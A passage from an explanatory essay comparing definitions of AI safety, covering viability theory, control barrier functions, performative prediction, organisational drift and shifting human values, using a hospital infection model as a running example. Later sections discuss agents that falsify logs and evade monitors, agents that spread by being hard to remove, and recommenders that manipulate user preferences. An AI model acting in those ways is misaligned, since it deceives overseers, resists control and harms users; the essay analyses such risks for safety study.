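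Both results assume that misses rise by exactly 2 a month. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a stricter kernel, which requires one strategy to work in every scenario within a stated range. If misses could rise by up to 3 a month, the hospital's kernel shrinks to 19 or fewer.

Some ranges are too wide for any strategy to cover. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, therefore replace certainty with a probability. A state is in their kernel if some strategy gives at least a probability β of staying within the limits throughout a stated period. If each month carries an independent 1% risk of exceeding the limits, the chance of staying within them is about 89% over one year and about 30% over ten.

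### Control barrier functions

A robot has to choose actions many times a second, so its engineers need a rule that it can apply quickly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey one such rule. The engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. They then require:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

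Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The robot may move towards the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If an action that satisfies the condition is always available, h is a control barrier function. A controller that always chooses such actions then makes the safe set forward invariant, provided the functions are smooth enough.

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres, and α(h) is 0.5h. Four metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At one metre the maximum is 0.5, and at the wall it is zero. Software can apply this limit as a filter on an ordinary controller. At four metres, the filter reduces a command of 3 metres per second to 2 and leaves a command of 1 unchanged.

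Ames and colleagues describe a test on a rebuilt Segway that had to stay within 15 degrees of upright. When someone kicked it, it stayed up with the filter and fell over without it. Limiting the angle alone would not have been enough, because the motors can't always keep a Segway upright once it is tipping fast. The engineers first had to work out which combinations of speed, angle and rate of tipping were recoverable. They used 75 values of each, which gives about 422,000 combinations. With ten variables, there would be more than five billion billion.

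The method also requires equations for how the system changes over time. Engineers have good ones for a Segway, but nobody has them for a hospital ward, let alone for a society that uses a powerful AI agent. The hospital's rise of 2 misses a month is only a forecast.

The mathematics also doesn't determine whom the limits protect. In another application, a team of robots had to stay a minimum distance apart and keep enough charge to reach a charging station. Ames and colleagues express each requirement as a function that must stay at or above zero, and the controller uses the lowest value. The method would work equally well if the engineers included the battery limit but left out the minimum distance.

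### How fast to follow a moving target

Some systems can stay within their limits only by learning, and they can learn too slowly or too quickly. Suppose the best threshold for flagging a patient drifts by 0.02 points a day. Each day the hospital gets a noisy estimate of it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model closes a fraction k of the gap:

new threshold = old threshold + k × (estimate − old threshold)

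The best threshold then moves again. The model's average lag stops growing when the daily correction, k × lag, equals the daily movement of 0.02, so the lag settles at 0.02/k.

The noise causes a second error. Each update keeps (1 − k)² of the existing variance and adds 0.25k², because each estimate has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25. The variance v settles where v = (1 − k)²v + 0.25k², which gives v = 0.25k/(2 − k). The total root-mean-square error is √(lag² + v).

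| k | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

At k = 0.1 the model is mostly out of date, and at k = 0.5 it mostly follows noise. The best value is about 0.17, though the error there is hardly lower than at 0.2.

If the best threshold starts to drift by 0.1 a day, the error at k = 0.2 rises to 0.53. Learning faster reduces the error, but only to 0.35, at k of about 0.46. If the hospital can tolerate an error of at most 0.3, no value of k is good enough once the drift exceeds about 0.067 a day, and the hospital would need better estimates. Halving their standard deviation would reduce the error to about 0.25 at k = 0.5.

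Accurate tracking does not necessarily limit harm, because the calculation treats a threshold that is 0.2 points too high the same as one that is 0.2 too low. The first misses infected patients, while the second sends doctors to people who are well. If the best threshold is falling, a model that lags will on average set it too high and miss infections.

### Speed of adaptation as a safety condition

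In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Tomashevskiy proposed including the speed of adaptation in the definition of safety. On this view, a situation may be unsafe because conditions are changing faster than the system can safely adapt, even if nothing in it is dangerous in itself.

The method compares the adaptation a system needs with the adaptation it can achieve. A neural network summarises recent experience as a list of numbers that describes current conditions, and another network forecasts that list a short time ahead. The distance between the two lists is the required adaptation, A. The achievable adaptation, C, comes from training records. It is a high quantile of the shifts after which the system brought its rate of unsafe events back below a tolerated level within a set time. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division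 by zero, the ratio is:

ρ = A / C

When ρ is above 1, the software lowers the highest risk it accepts for any single action:

accepted risk = normal accepted risk − λ × (ρ − 1)

Suppose C is 2 and the forecast shift is 3, so ρ is 1.5. If the normal accepted risk is 0.10 and λ is 0.08, the accepted risk falls to 0.06. The software then blocks an action with an estimated risk of 0.08, which it would normally allow, and replaces it with the least risky action available. Tomashevskiy also tested using ρ during learning to reduce the reward for risky actions when ρ is above 1.

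The paper sketches proofs of two lemmas and a proposition but gives no unconditional guarantee of safety. The first lemma applies if outcomes and their danger change at most in proportion to the change in conditions. The chance of an unsafe state is then at most α + Lδ, where α is the chance before the shift, δ is the size of the shift and L measures how sensitive safety is to it. The second lemma largely restates how C was calculated. The proposition is that replacing a blocked action with a less risky one doesn't increase the predicted risk of the next step, provided the estimates rank the actions correctly. This covers only one step, so a series of such steps could still take a system out of its viability kernel.

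C also has a weakness, because its calculation uses only shifts the system recovered from. Suppose that in training the system recovered from 40 of 50 shifts of size 1 and from 10 of 50 shifts of size 3. A fifth of its 50 recoveries followed shifts of size 3, so the 90% quantile is 3. The software would treat shifts of size 3 as manageable, even though the system failed to recover from 80% of them. The developer should also require a minimum recovery rate at each size.

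Tomashevskiy tested the method in a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway, where traffic density, speed and aggressiveness changed suddenly. Each version trained for 20,000 steps, with ten repetitions. The table shows the share of unsafe steps, with 95% confidence intervals for the first measure.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
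|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Blocked actions only | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Both mechanisms together did best just after a change, but their interval overlaps the one for blocking alone. Blocking alone did better on the other two measures. Conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained hundreds of other changes. The results therefore don't show how quickly the car recovered from any single change.

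They also don't show that the ratio itself was useful. Tomashevskiy didn't compare the method with a filter that blocks risky actions at a fixed threshold, which might have prevented just as many unsafe events. The paper also lacks a full analysis of how well the car performed its task, and a car can reduce its collisions by driving so cautiously that it fails to merge. The evidence for this way of measuring the comparison is thin, but the comparison itself still seems right, since the tracking example shows that a learner can face a drift it can't follow at any learning rate.

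### Safety through exposure to threats

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a system more adaptable by repeatedly exposing it to threats, much as an immune system develops through contact with disease. The paper calls this "safe-by-coevolution". The approach resembles Jin and Lee's antifragile one but has a more detailed design. A fast model screens the system's inputs and outputs, and a slower one reasons about difficult cases. In a "safety wind tunnel", an attacker generates threats and a verifier checks the responses. Incidents from real use help keep the threats realistic.

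Sun and colleagues support the design with an argument by induction. They assume that the first system is within a safety margin, M, and that each update of a system within M produces another system within M. It follows that every later version is within M. In viability theory, the second assumption means that M is forward invariant under updates. A developer would need to prove this assumption, but the paper is a position paper without experiments. Even a small failure rate would matter. If each update independently had a 99.9% chance of staying within the margin, the chance that 1,000 updates in a row would do so is about 37%.

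Sun and colleagues do plan for failure. When the system detects a serious breach or a major change in conditions, it stops, redefines its safety margin and rebuilds a safe version of itself from trusted earlier parts. This could work for the hospital if the system detects the problem early. They acknowledge that living things can survive many individual failures, whereas an advanced AI system must avoid any irreversible one. The worst threats must therefore stay in the wind tunnel, where the system meets only the threats that the attacker can produce.

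Another problem with the comparison to immunity is that an immune system protects its owner. In the early twentieth century, Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without falling ill and infected dozens of people. Her essential variables stayed within their limits. An AI system could likewise become very good at resisting threats to itself while remaining a threat to others.

### Fit without safety

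A tapeworm is an even simpler counterexample. It can live in a person's gut for years, so it fits its environment very well by the test of survival. Many tapeworms do little damage, but a system that depends on people could still harm them, because dependence protects a host only as far as the parasite needs it to be healthy. Rabies spreads partly by making infected animals bite, and it nearly always kills them.

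Products can succeed in the same way. A product has product–market fit when it meets strong demand, and cigarettes had it for generations while killing a large share of lifelong smokers. Suppose a company updates a companion chatbot based on how long people talk to it. Average use rises from one hour a day to three, and 95% of users renew their subscriptions, but many sleep badly and stop seeing friends. The same changes that harm these people have made the chatbot track its users' behaviour more accurately and made it more likely to survive as a product.

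Survival isn't necessary for safety either. An electrical fuse protects a house by destroying itself.

An argument from evolution strengthens this objection. If AI systems vary, and people or the systems themselves copy some versions more than others, features that help a version persist will spread, even if no version wants to survive. Those features could include being hard to switch off or using resources that people need.

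Suppose companies run many copies of two agents that do the same job. The first is easy to replace, but the second is so tied into their other software that removing it is expensive. The second starts as 1% of all copies, and the ratio of its copies to the first agent's grows by 20% with each round of purchases. After 26 rounds it is in the majority. If inspectors find and remove a quarter of the second agent's copies in every round, the ratio falls by 10% a round instead. If they find and remove only a tenth, the ratio still grows by 8% a round, and the second agent reaches a majority after 60 rounds.

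The strongest version of the argument is that nobody can safely build AI with broadly human abilities. On this view, such a system would have more unforeseen effects on the world than any controller could manage, and selection would act through every gap in control until it overrode the designers' goals. Critics reply that engineers keep failure rates low in many complicated systems, and that small errors don't always build up.

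The example of the two agents suggests that the outcome depends on whether people can find and remove harmful variants faster than those variants spread. That might be impossible for some future systems, but the general argument doesn't prove that it is. People also do much of the selecting. If hospitals copy whichever model misses the fewest infections, selection favours models that find infections, at least in the patients the hospitals test. The argument is still a good reason not to treat a system's long survival as evidence that it is safe.

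### Limits that protect people

A defender of fit can reply that the limits have to concern people. Ashby already discussed a car this way, by its effects on the passengers. The roof keeps them dry, the springs reduce the stress on their bones, and the brakes help them avoid the much greater stress of a collision. The car's own condition matters only because people depend on it, just as a ventilator's battery matters because a patient needs the air.

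This reply works for the tapeworm, the cigarette and the chatbot if someone chooses the right variables. Ashby saw that survival might be too narrow a standard even for people. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admitted that the question was not easy to answer. A hospital could keep most of its patients' vital signs within limits by sedating them all. Ruling this out would require limits on lost freedom as well as on illness, and those limits can't come from the theory of viability.

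Once the limits concern people, fit becomes very hard to distinguish from acceptable risk over time. Doyen and De Lara require stated quantities to stay within their limits for a stated period with a probability of at least β. An engineer could write the same condition as a limit of 1 − β on the risk of exceeding them. Defining safety as acceptable risk is better in one respect, because it includes severity. Under Doyen and De Lara's condition, a month with 26 missed infections per 1,000 counts as the same failure as a month with 100, unless the hospital sets a separate, stricter probability for the worse case.

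So fit doesn't seem to be a separate standard of safety, but thinking about viability can reveal risks that a safety claim leaves out. Suppose two hospitals each miss 22 infected patients per 1,000 this month, the limit is 25, and the misses are rising by 2 a month. One hospital can install a new version within a month, but the other needs three months. Their present risk is the same, but only the first can stay within the limit. An assessment of risk over the next three months would also show this if it included how quickly each hospital can respond.

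A claim for a fixed period can also be true and still leave the hospital in trouble when the period ends. If the hospital misses 25 per 1,000 in December and has no new version on order, its claim holds for the year, but it will break the limit in January whatever it does. Doyen and De Lara's method allows a separate condition on the final state, so the hospital could add to its claim that it will end the year with at most 21 misses per 1,000, or with a new version due before the misses pass 25.

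## When the system changes the world it operates in

In the last example, the hospital's misses rose by 2 a month whatever its model did. But many AI systems help cause the changes they must then handle. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky and the bank charges more interest, the borrower becomes more likely to default. If an app sends every driver down an empty road, the road fills up. The next version of the model is then trained on data that the previous version helped shape.

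### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model would have a lower loss. Retraining a stable model on that data therefore returns the same model.

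Suppose the hospital adds a second model, which predicts how likely an infected patient is to become critically ill. Among patients with a certain set of readings, 30% would become critically ill without treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the prediction is higher, so that:

observed risk = 0.30 − 0.5 × prediction

The first version of the model learned from untreated patients and predicts a 30% risk of critical illness. Doctors treat patients based on this prediction, and only 15% become critically ill. The supplier retrains the model on these results, so it now predicts 15%. Doctors then treat less intensively, and the observed risk rises to 22.5%. After the next retraining it is 18.75%, and it eventually settles at 20%, where the predicted and observed risks match (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20).

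The model now matches its data perfectly, but it still understates the danger of withholding treatment. If a manager short of drugs takes the predicted 20% as the patients' risk without treatment and stops treating them, 300 in every 1,000 will become critically ill, not 200. The prediction is correct only if doctors keep responding to it as before.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

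ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. They measure this movement by how much probability has to be shifted, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
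- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. A loss that curves steeply around its lowest point has one clear best model, and a small change in the data can't move that point far.

The proof tracks how a change in the model affects the next round of retraining. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the curvature is at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than one, each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before.

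With squared error as the loss, the hospital's β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. Here ε is 0.5, because each extra point of predicted risk lowers the observed risk by half a point. The prediction starts 10 points from its stable value, and that distance halves each time, to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

If the treatment were twice as effective, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. A prediction of 30% would reduce the observed risk to zero. The next version would predict zero, nobody would get treatment, and 30% would become critically ill. Retraining would repeat this cycle forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Here, pooling equal numbers of patients from the first two rounds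 gives 15%, which is the stable value.

A sharp cut-off can also prevent the predictions from converging. Suppose the treatment has its original effect, but the hospital gives it only to patients with a predicted risk above 25%. The model predicts 30%, treatment lowers the observed risk to 15%, and the next version predicts 15%. Because that is below the cut-off, nobody gets treatment and the observed risk returns to 30%. No stable prediction exists, because a tiny change in the prediction near 25% determines whether patients are treated. Cut-offs are common in medicine, so a hospital that retrains its models should check for this.

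### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose staff at another hospital spend less time on patients whom the model expects to deteriorate. The observed risk there is 0.10 + 0.5 × prediction, which also settles at 20%. Both hospitals now have a stable model that correctly predicts a 20% risk. If doctors ignored the model, the risk would rise to 30% in the first hospital and fall to 10% in the second. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not show which hospital's model was protecting patients.

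*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible performative risk. The same can happen in a hospital. If the observed risk is 0.20 + 0.6 × prediction, ε is 0.6, so the convergence condition holds. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 50%, half the patients become critically ill, and the average squared error is 0.25. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of only 0.20, because 20% of patients would become critically ill.

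Performative optimality isn't a definition of safety either. In the first hospital, the prediction with the lowest performative risk is 27.5%, although only 16.25% of patients then become critically ill. Exaggerating lowers the performative risk because it leads to more treatment, and outcomes are easier to predict when most patients recover. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small compared with γ. Here they are 7.5 percentage points apart, but the proof guarantees only that they are within 50 points of each other.

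The hospital would do better to ask for each patient's predicted risk both with and without the usual treatment. Doctors need both predictions to decide whom to treat, and neither has to be distorted to influence their decisions.

### Measuring the model's own effect

The second of those predictions is hard to check when nearly everyone gets treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone trains or deploys a model, then comparing the outcomes. They estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as:

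N = 3.841 × (2S − S²) / (2D²)

S is the sum of the two groups' rates, D is the difference between them, and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other become critically ill, N is about 144. A trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected result only just reaches the threshold. A trial with twice as many patients would detect it about four times in five. If the rates were 30% and 28%, N would be nearly 4,000.

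Such a trial can harm patients. If the random predictions led doctors to leave 144 people untreated, about 14 more of them would become critically ill than with the usual treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise that intervention testing can be ethically doubtful in healthcare. Their formula assumes that the prediction affects everyone the same way, so a trial could show no effect if a prediction helped younger patients as much as it harmed elderly ones.

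*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a way to estimate the untreated risk without an untreated group. It uses the predictions of three successive versions of the model, which in the hospital were 30%, 15% and 22.5%. The strength of the feedback is the second change in prediction divided by the first, or 7.5/(−15) = −0.5. This means that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. Adding half of the first prediction to the second therefore gives the untreated risk, 15% + 15% = 30%.

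This calculation works only if nothing else changes between versions. Suppose the disease becomes milder before the second retraining, and the untreated risk falls to 24%. The third version then predicts 16.5%. The same calculation now gives a feedback strength of −0.1 and an untreated risk of 18%, so the hospital would conclude that treatment hardly matters. Hardt acknowledges that successive changes don't isolate the feedback when the environment is also changing.

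The method also needs predictions that still change from one version of the model to the next. Once every version predicts 20%, the newest data can't show what would happen at 10% or 30%. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a related problem, called "bursting", that engineers had with adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. A controller would run smoothly for a long time, but its inputs were too uniform to determine its settings correctly. The settings drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. A hospital should therefore keep the early versions of its model and the records from that time, even after the predictions settle.

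### Feedback through language

Language models can have this kind of effect on a much larger scale. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects several measurements. In about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. A synthetic-control analysis, which estimates how often people would have used the words without ChatGPT, attributes the rise to the model. Unusual vocabulary also implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts in PubMed in 2024.

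These figures show models influencing people, but not that later models got worse by learning from the results, although new training data can easily include such abstracts. Whether the feedback loop would settle depends on how strong it is. Suppose a model uses a word five times as often as its training text does, and a tenth of the next model's training text comes from this model. If people's own usage doesn't change, the word settles at 1.8 times its human frequency in the training text. If a quarter of the text comes from the model, the word's frequency grows by more than a quarter with every generation, at least while the word is still rare. Hardt cites research in which fresh or accumulated human data stabilised such loops.

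An overused word is harmless in a podcast, but changes in wording can affect the hospital's infection model, which uses doctors' notes. Suppose the doctors start using a writing assistant that changes "looks terrible, can't say why" to "condition under review". The infection model loses a useful warning sign and misses more patients. Both products may have passed all their tests, the assistant for clear and polite writing and the infection model on notes that doctors wrote themselves. Neither supplier would have found the problem by testing its own product more thoroughly.

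### Safety as a property of interactions

Engineers have studied accidents of this kind for decades. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) uses systems theory to explain losses as different as the friendly-fire downing of an American helicopter and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. In her account, safety emerges from the interactions among a system's parts, including the people. Engineers make a system safe by setting and enforcing constraints on those interactions. Accidents happen when the enforcement is inadequate, which is possible even if every part works as designed.

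*Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes one of her example constraints, that the power must never be on while the access door is open. Inspecting only the door or only the power supply can't establish that this constraint will hold. For the hospital, a constraint might be that a nurse examines every unflagged patient each day.

Someone then has to enforce it. An essay on AI that borrows the title of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* lists what any such controller needs: a way to sense what is happening, an understanding of it, a sound way to decide, and the means to act. The nurse in charge of the ward needs a list of patients nobody has examined, a realistic idea of how often the model misses an infection, a rule for short-staffed days, and the authority to call in more staff. If the list stops updating, the ward becomes more dangerous even though the model hasn't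 changed.

This way of thinking can make responsibility harder to assign. A supplier whose model misses too many patients can blame the nurses, the nurses can blame the managers, and both may be partly right. Constraints help only if the hospital names a person to enforce each one.

### How organisations drift towards accidents

Even a well-enforced constraint may weaken over time. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff save effort to keep their workload acceptable. Together they tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, without anyone choosing to make it dangerous.

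One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The background included heavier equipment, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, time pressure and a changed docking procedure. Different people had made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, mostly to save money or time in their own part of the business, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen argues that if one mistake had not triggered such an accident, another probably would have later.

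Backup measures can hide the drift, because removing one of them usually has no immediate effect. Suppose the hospital's infection model misses 20 infected patients per 1,000, and the nurses' daily examinations find 15 of them, so 5 get treatment late. The model has a good reputation, so each quarter the nurses spend a little less time on unflagged patients and find a fifth fewer of the missed infections than the quarter before. After a year the model's own figures are unchanged, but the nurses find only about 6 of the 20 patients it misses, and about 14 per 1,000 get treatment late. On a ward with 200 patients a month, that is a rise from one late treatment to about three, which staff could easily put down to bad luck.

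If the new strain from the earlier example then arrives, the model misses 65 patients per 1,000. About 16 of them would get treatment late with the original examinations, compared with about 45 with the weakened ones.

Retraining can also hide drift. Suppose doctors in the hospital that predicts critical illness gradually pay less attention to the score, so that a prediction lowers the risk by only 0.2 times its value, down from 0.5 times. The stable prediction rises from 20% to 25%, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 become critically ill. Because retraining adjusts the model to the worse results, its predictions still match the data, and anyone who judged the system by its accuracy would see nothing wrong. Perdomo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when someone deploys it.

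The evidence that organisations generally drift is weaker than the evidence that some have. Rasmussen draws on investigations of disasters, and investigators rarely study companies that cut costs and had no disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but the simulation starts from Rasmussen's assumptions, so it mainly shows that they are consistent with each other. "High reliability" organisations avoid major accidents for long periods through constant training, redundancy and a strong safety culture. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that these practices slow the drift but do not eliminate it, and that the danger becomes clear when an emergency requires people to follow procedures they have stopped using.

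Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins are enough, because people adapt and use them up. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The hospital could display the number of late treatments next to the number of missed flags every month, and occasionally run a day without the model so that nurses keep their skills.

### Deciding which constraints to set

Leveson's method requires a list of unacceptable losses, and people may disagree about what belongs on it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics can't settle such disagreements. They distinguish uncertainty about an existing standard, which more data may reduce, from indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet.

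Giving more patients antibiotics, for example, might prevent some critical illness on the ward this year but lead to more resistant infections in the town later. The hospital can estimate both effects but has no common unit for comparing them, and neither option may be clearly better. Dobbe and colleagues call this a hard choice, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. They want developers to discuss it openly with the people affected, instead of settling it unnoticed when they choose what the model should optimise.

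They also want channels for dissent, meaning deliberate feedback that is unlike anything the system has received before and challenges the consensus on how it should work. This is a useful warning for anyone who retrains a model on user feedback. If one nurse keeps reporting that the score makes no sense for patients with dementia, retraining may treat her reports as noise even though she has found a group that the designers forgot.

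Dobbe and colleagues hope that such channels will let developers address safety issues "exhaustively", which seems too optimistic. A patient whose infection the model missed may never learn that a model was involved, and people in the town who later catch a resistant infection have no reason to contact the hospital. The hospital therefore still has to look for harms that nobody reports.

### What an assessment of the model can establish

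Suppose a clinic with the same kind of patients, but without the treatment, installs the hospital's settled model. The model predicts a risk of 20%, but 30% of the patients become critically ill. The weights and the patients' readings are the same in both places, so the model alone can't explain the difference in outcomes. This is the basic argument that safety isn't a property of a model. Harm also depends on what people do with the model's outputs, what else they can do and who checks the result, so inspecting the weights can't by itself establish that the model is safe to use.

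The number of copies matters too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. If 100 hospitals use different models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to recognise a new strain, on average one hospital fails, and it can send its patients elsewhere. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many runs together behaved in ways that assessing single runs would not have shown.

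Some properties of a model nevertheless matter in every setting. For example, every operator has reason to worry about an agent that tends to falsify its logs. Suppose agent A tries to falsify its logs in one task out of 1,000 and agent B in one out of 100,000. Suppose also that one company's monitor catches 99.9% of attempts and another's catches 50%.

| Undetected attempts per million tasks | Monitor catches 99.9% | Monitor catches 50% |
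|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 500 |
| Agent B | 0.01 | 5 |

Agent B is safer in both companies, so testing the agents before choosing one is worthwhile. But Agent A with the good monitor has fewer undetected attempts than Agent B with the poor one, so neither company can tell from the test how much risk it is taking. Similarly, toxicologists can measure how poisonous a chemical is without knowing how much of it people will swallow. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore use theories of accidents to assess the surroundings and AI safety principles to assess the risks that come with greater intelligence.

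The table treats the monitor's success rate as independent of the agent, which is reasonable for a simple program. The essay on Leveson's book argues that advanced AI is different because it can, in principle, act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, from the logs to the regulators. If agent A worked out which logs the better monitor reads and cut the monitor's success rate from 99.9% to 50%, undetected attempts would rise from 1 to 500 per million tasks. A company therefore can't rely on a monitor it has tested only against weaker agents.

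## When people's goals and values change

A system can weaken safeguards other than a monitor. The hospital's limit of 25 missed infections per 1,000 patients lasts only as long as people want it, and the system may influence what they want. People also change their minds for their own reasons. Under the last definition being compared, a system is safe if what it pursues keeps matching what people want as their wants change. Anyone applying this definition must decide which changes the system should follow.

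### Four kinds of change

Suppose the hospital tells its infection model to send flags to doctors' phones instead of the ward computer. The hospital has changed an instruction, but it still wants early treatment. If isolation beds run short and the hospital becomes less willing to accept false alarms, its preference has changed. The old balance between missed infections and false alarms suited the hospital at the time, so nobody needs to re-examine last year's decisions.

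A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of the American doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. The norm had reversed, although some patients would still rather not know.

Many people would also say that the earlier doctors were morally mistaken, because deceiving those patients was wrong even when most of the profession approved. This is a stronger claim than saying that the norm changed, since it applies the new standard to the past. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "moral progress" for improvements in a society's moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery. Describing abolition only as a change in norms leaves out that it corrected a moral mistake.

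A system that learns from behaviour can't easily tell why people's behaviour has changed. Suppose doctors start to dismiss more flags for patients over 90. They may have received an order, come to dislike putting frail people through invasive tests, adopted a new professional norm, or realised that their old practice was cruel. They may also have become careless about the very old. The record of dismissed flags could look the same in every case.

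### A target fixed at training

Common alignment methods start from a record of what some people wanted at some time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that both methods fix the target when developers collect the data, and that the target doesn't update automatically during deployment.

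Developers can also write a document of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to follow it. People can inspect and revise a constitution more easily than a reward model. How quickly it goes out of date depends partly on how much it leaves to judgement. For example, the principle "be honest with patients" could still apply after a change in medical practice made the rule "never discuss a diagnosis by phone" obsolete.

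A personal assistant with a memory keeps learning about its user, but what it has learned always comes from the past. To study the effects, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant and with values represented by 60 numbers. The "environment" is the set of values that would serve a user best under present conditions, and it drifts or suddenly jumps. At each step:

- the assistant's model of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values
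- the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the environment and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's model
- the user's friends and random exploration also shift the user's values.

For a single user, without friends or randomness, and with an environment that drifts at a constant speed, the user ends up behind by:

lag in steps = (1 + α/λ) / w

With the default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind the environment, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the user would be 24 steps behind.

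The assistant trails the user by 1/λ, or ten steps, however strongly it pulls. The user may not notice this lag, because simulated users judge an assistant only by how well it matches their own values. At a drift of 0.002 per step, the usage formula gives a 99.8% chance that the user relies on the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Users took longer to recover from a jump in the environment when their assistants' pull on them (α) was stronger. In one 150-step run with an extreme jump at step 30, users recovered quickly when α was 0.1 but stayed far behind when it was 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues describe the users who stayed behind as trapped, but they may only have been recovering slowly. In the single-user equations, with the other settings at their defaults and no further drift, 6% of the gap remains 120 steps after the jump when α is 0.1, and about 37% when it is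 0.5. At 0.5, the gap takes about 350 steps to shrink to 6%.

Slower users can also hold back institutions that follow public opinion. If institutions adjust to users as fast as users learn from their environment, society without assistants changes at half the speed of outside events. With default assistants, it changes at a third of that speed.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift a larger α always increases the total error. They acknowledge that α measures influence and that their term for it, "alignment strength", is unusual. The term makes the result sound like an argument against alignment. The result also follows almost directly from the setup, because the assistant can pull users only towards their past and never helps them learn.

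A more serious problem is that the simulation treats every change in the environment as an improvement. If a society stopped protecting a minority's rights, the simulation would count people who still defended those rights as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model can't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that attachment to past values might sometimes protect people. They propose assistants that exert less pull on users and learn faster when those users fall behind, but this would require a way to tell which changes are improvements.

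### Preferences that a system can influence

Nothing rewards the assistants in that simulation for influencing people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can earn more by doing so. They use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds one element, θ, to the standard description of a system that acts in steps. θ stands for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a affects both the next state of the world and the next θ:

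- probability of the next state s′ and cognitive state θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)
- reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which θ someone uses to judge it.

In one example, a recommender decides whether to show Bob conspiracy content. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences. But showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each showing scores +100 by his new preferences. Showing nothing scores 0 and returns him to his original state. The table compares three ways of judging the recommender.

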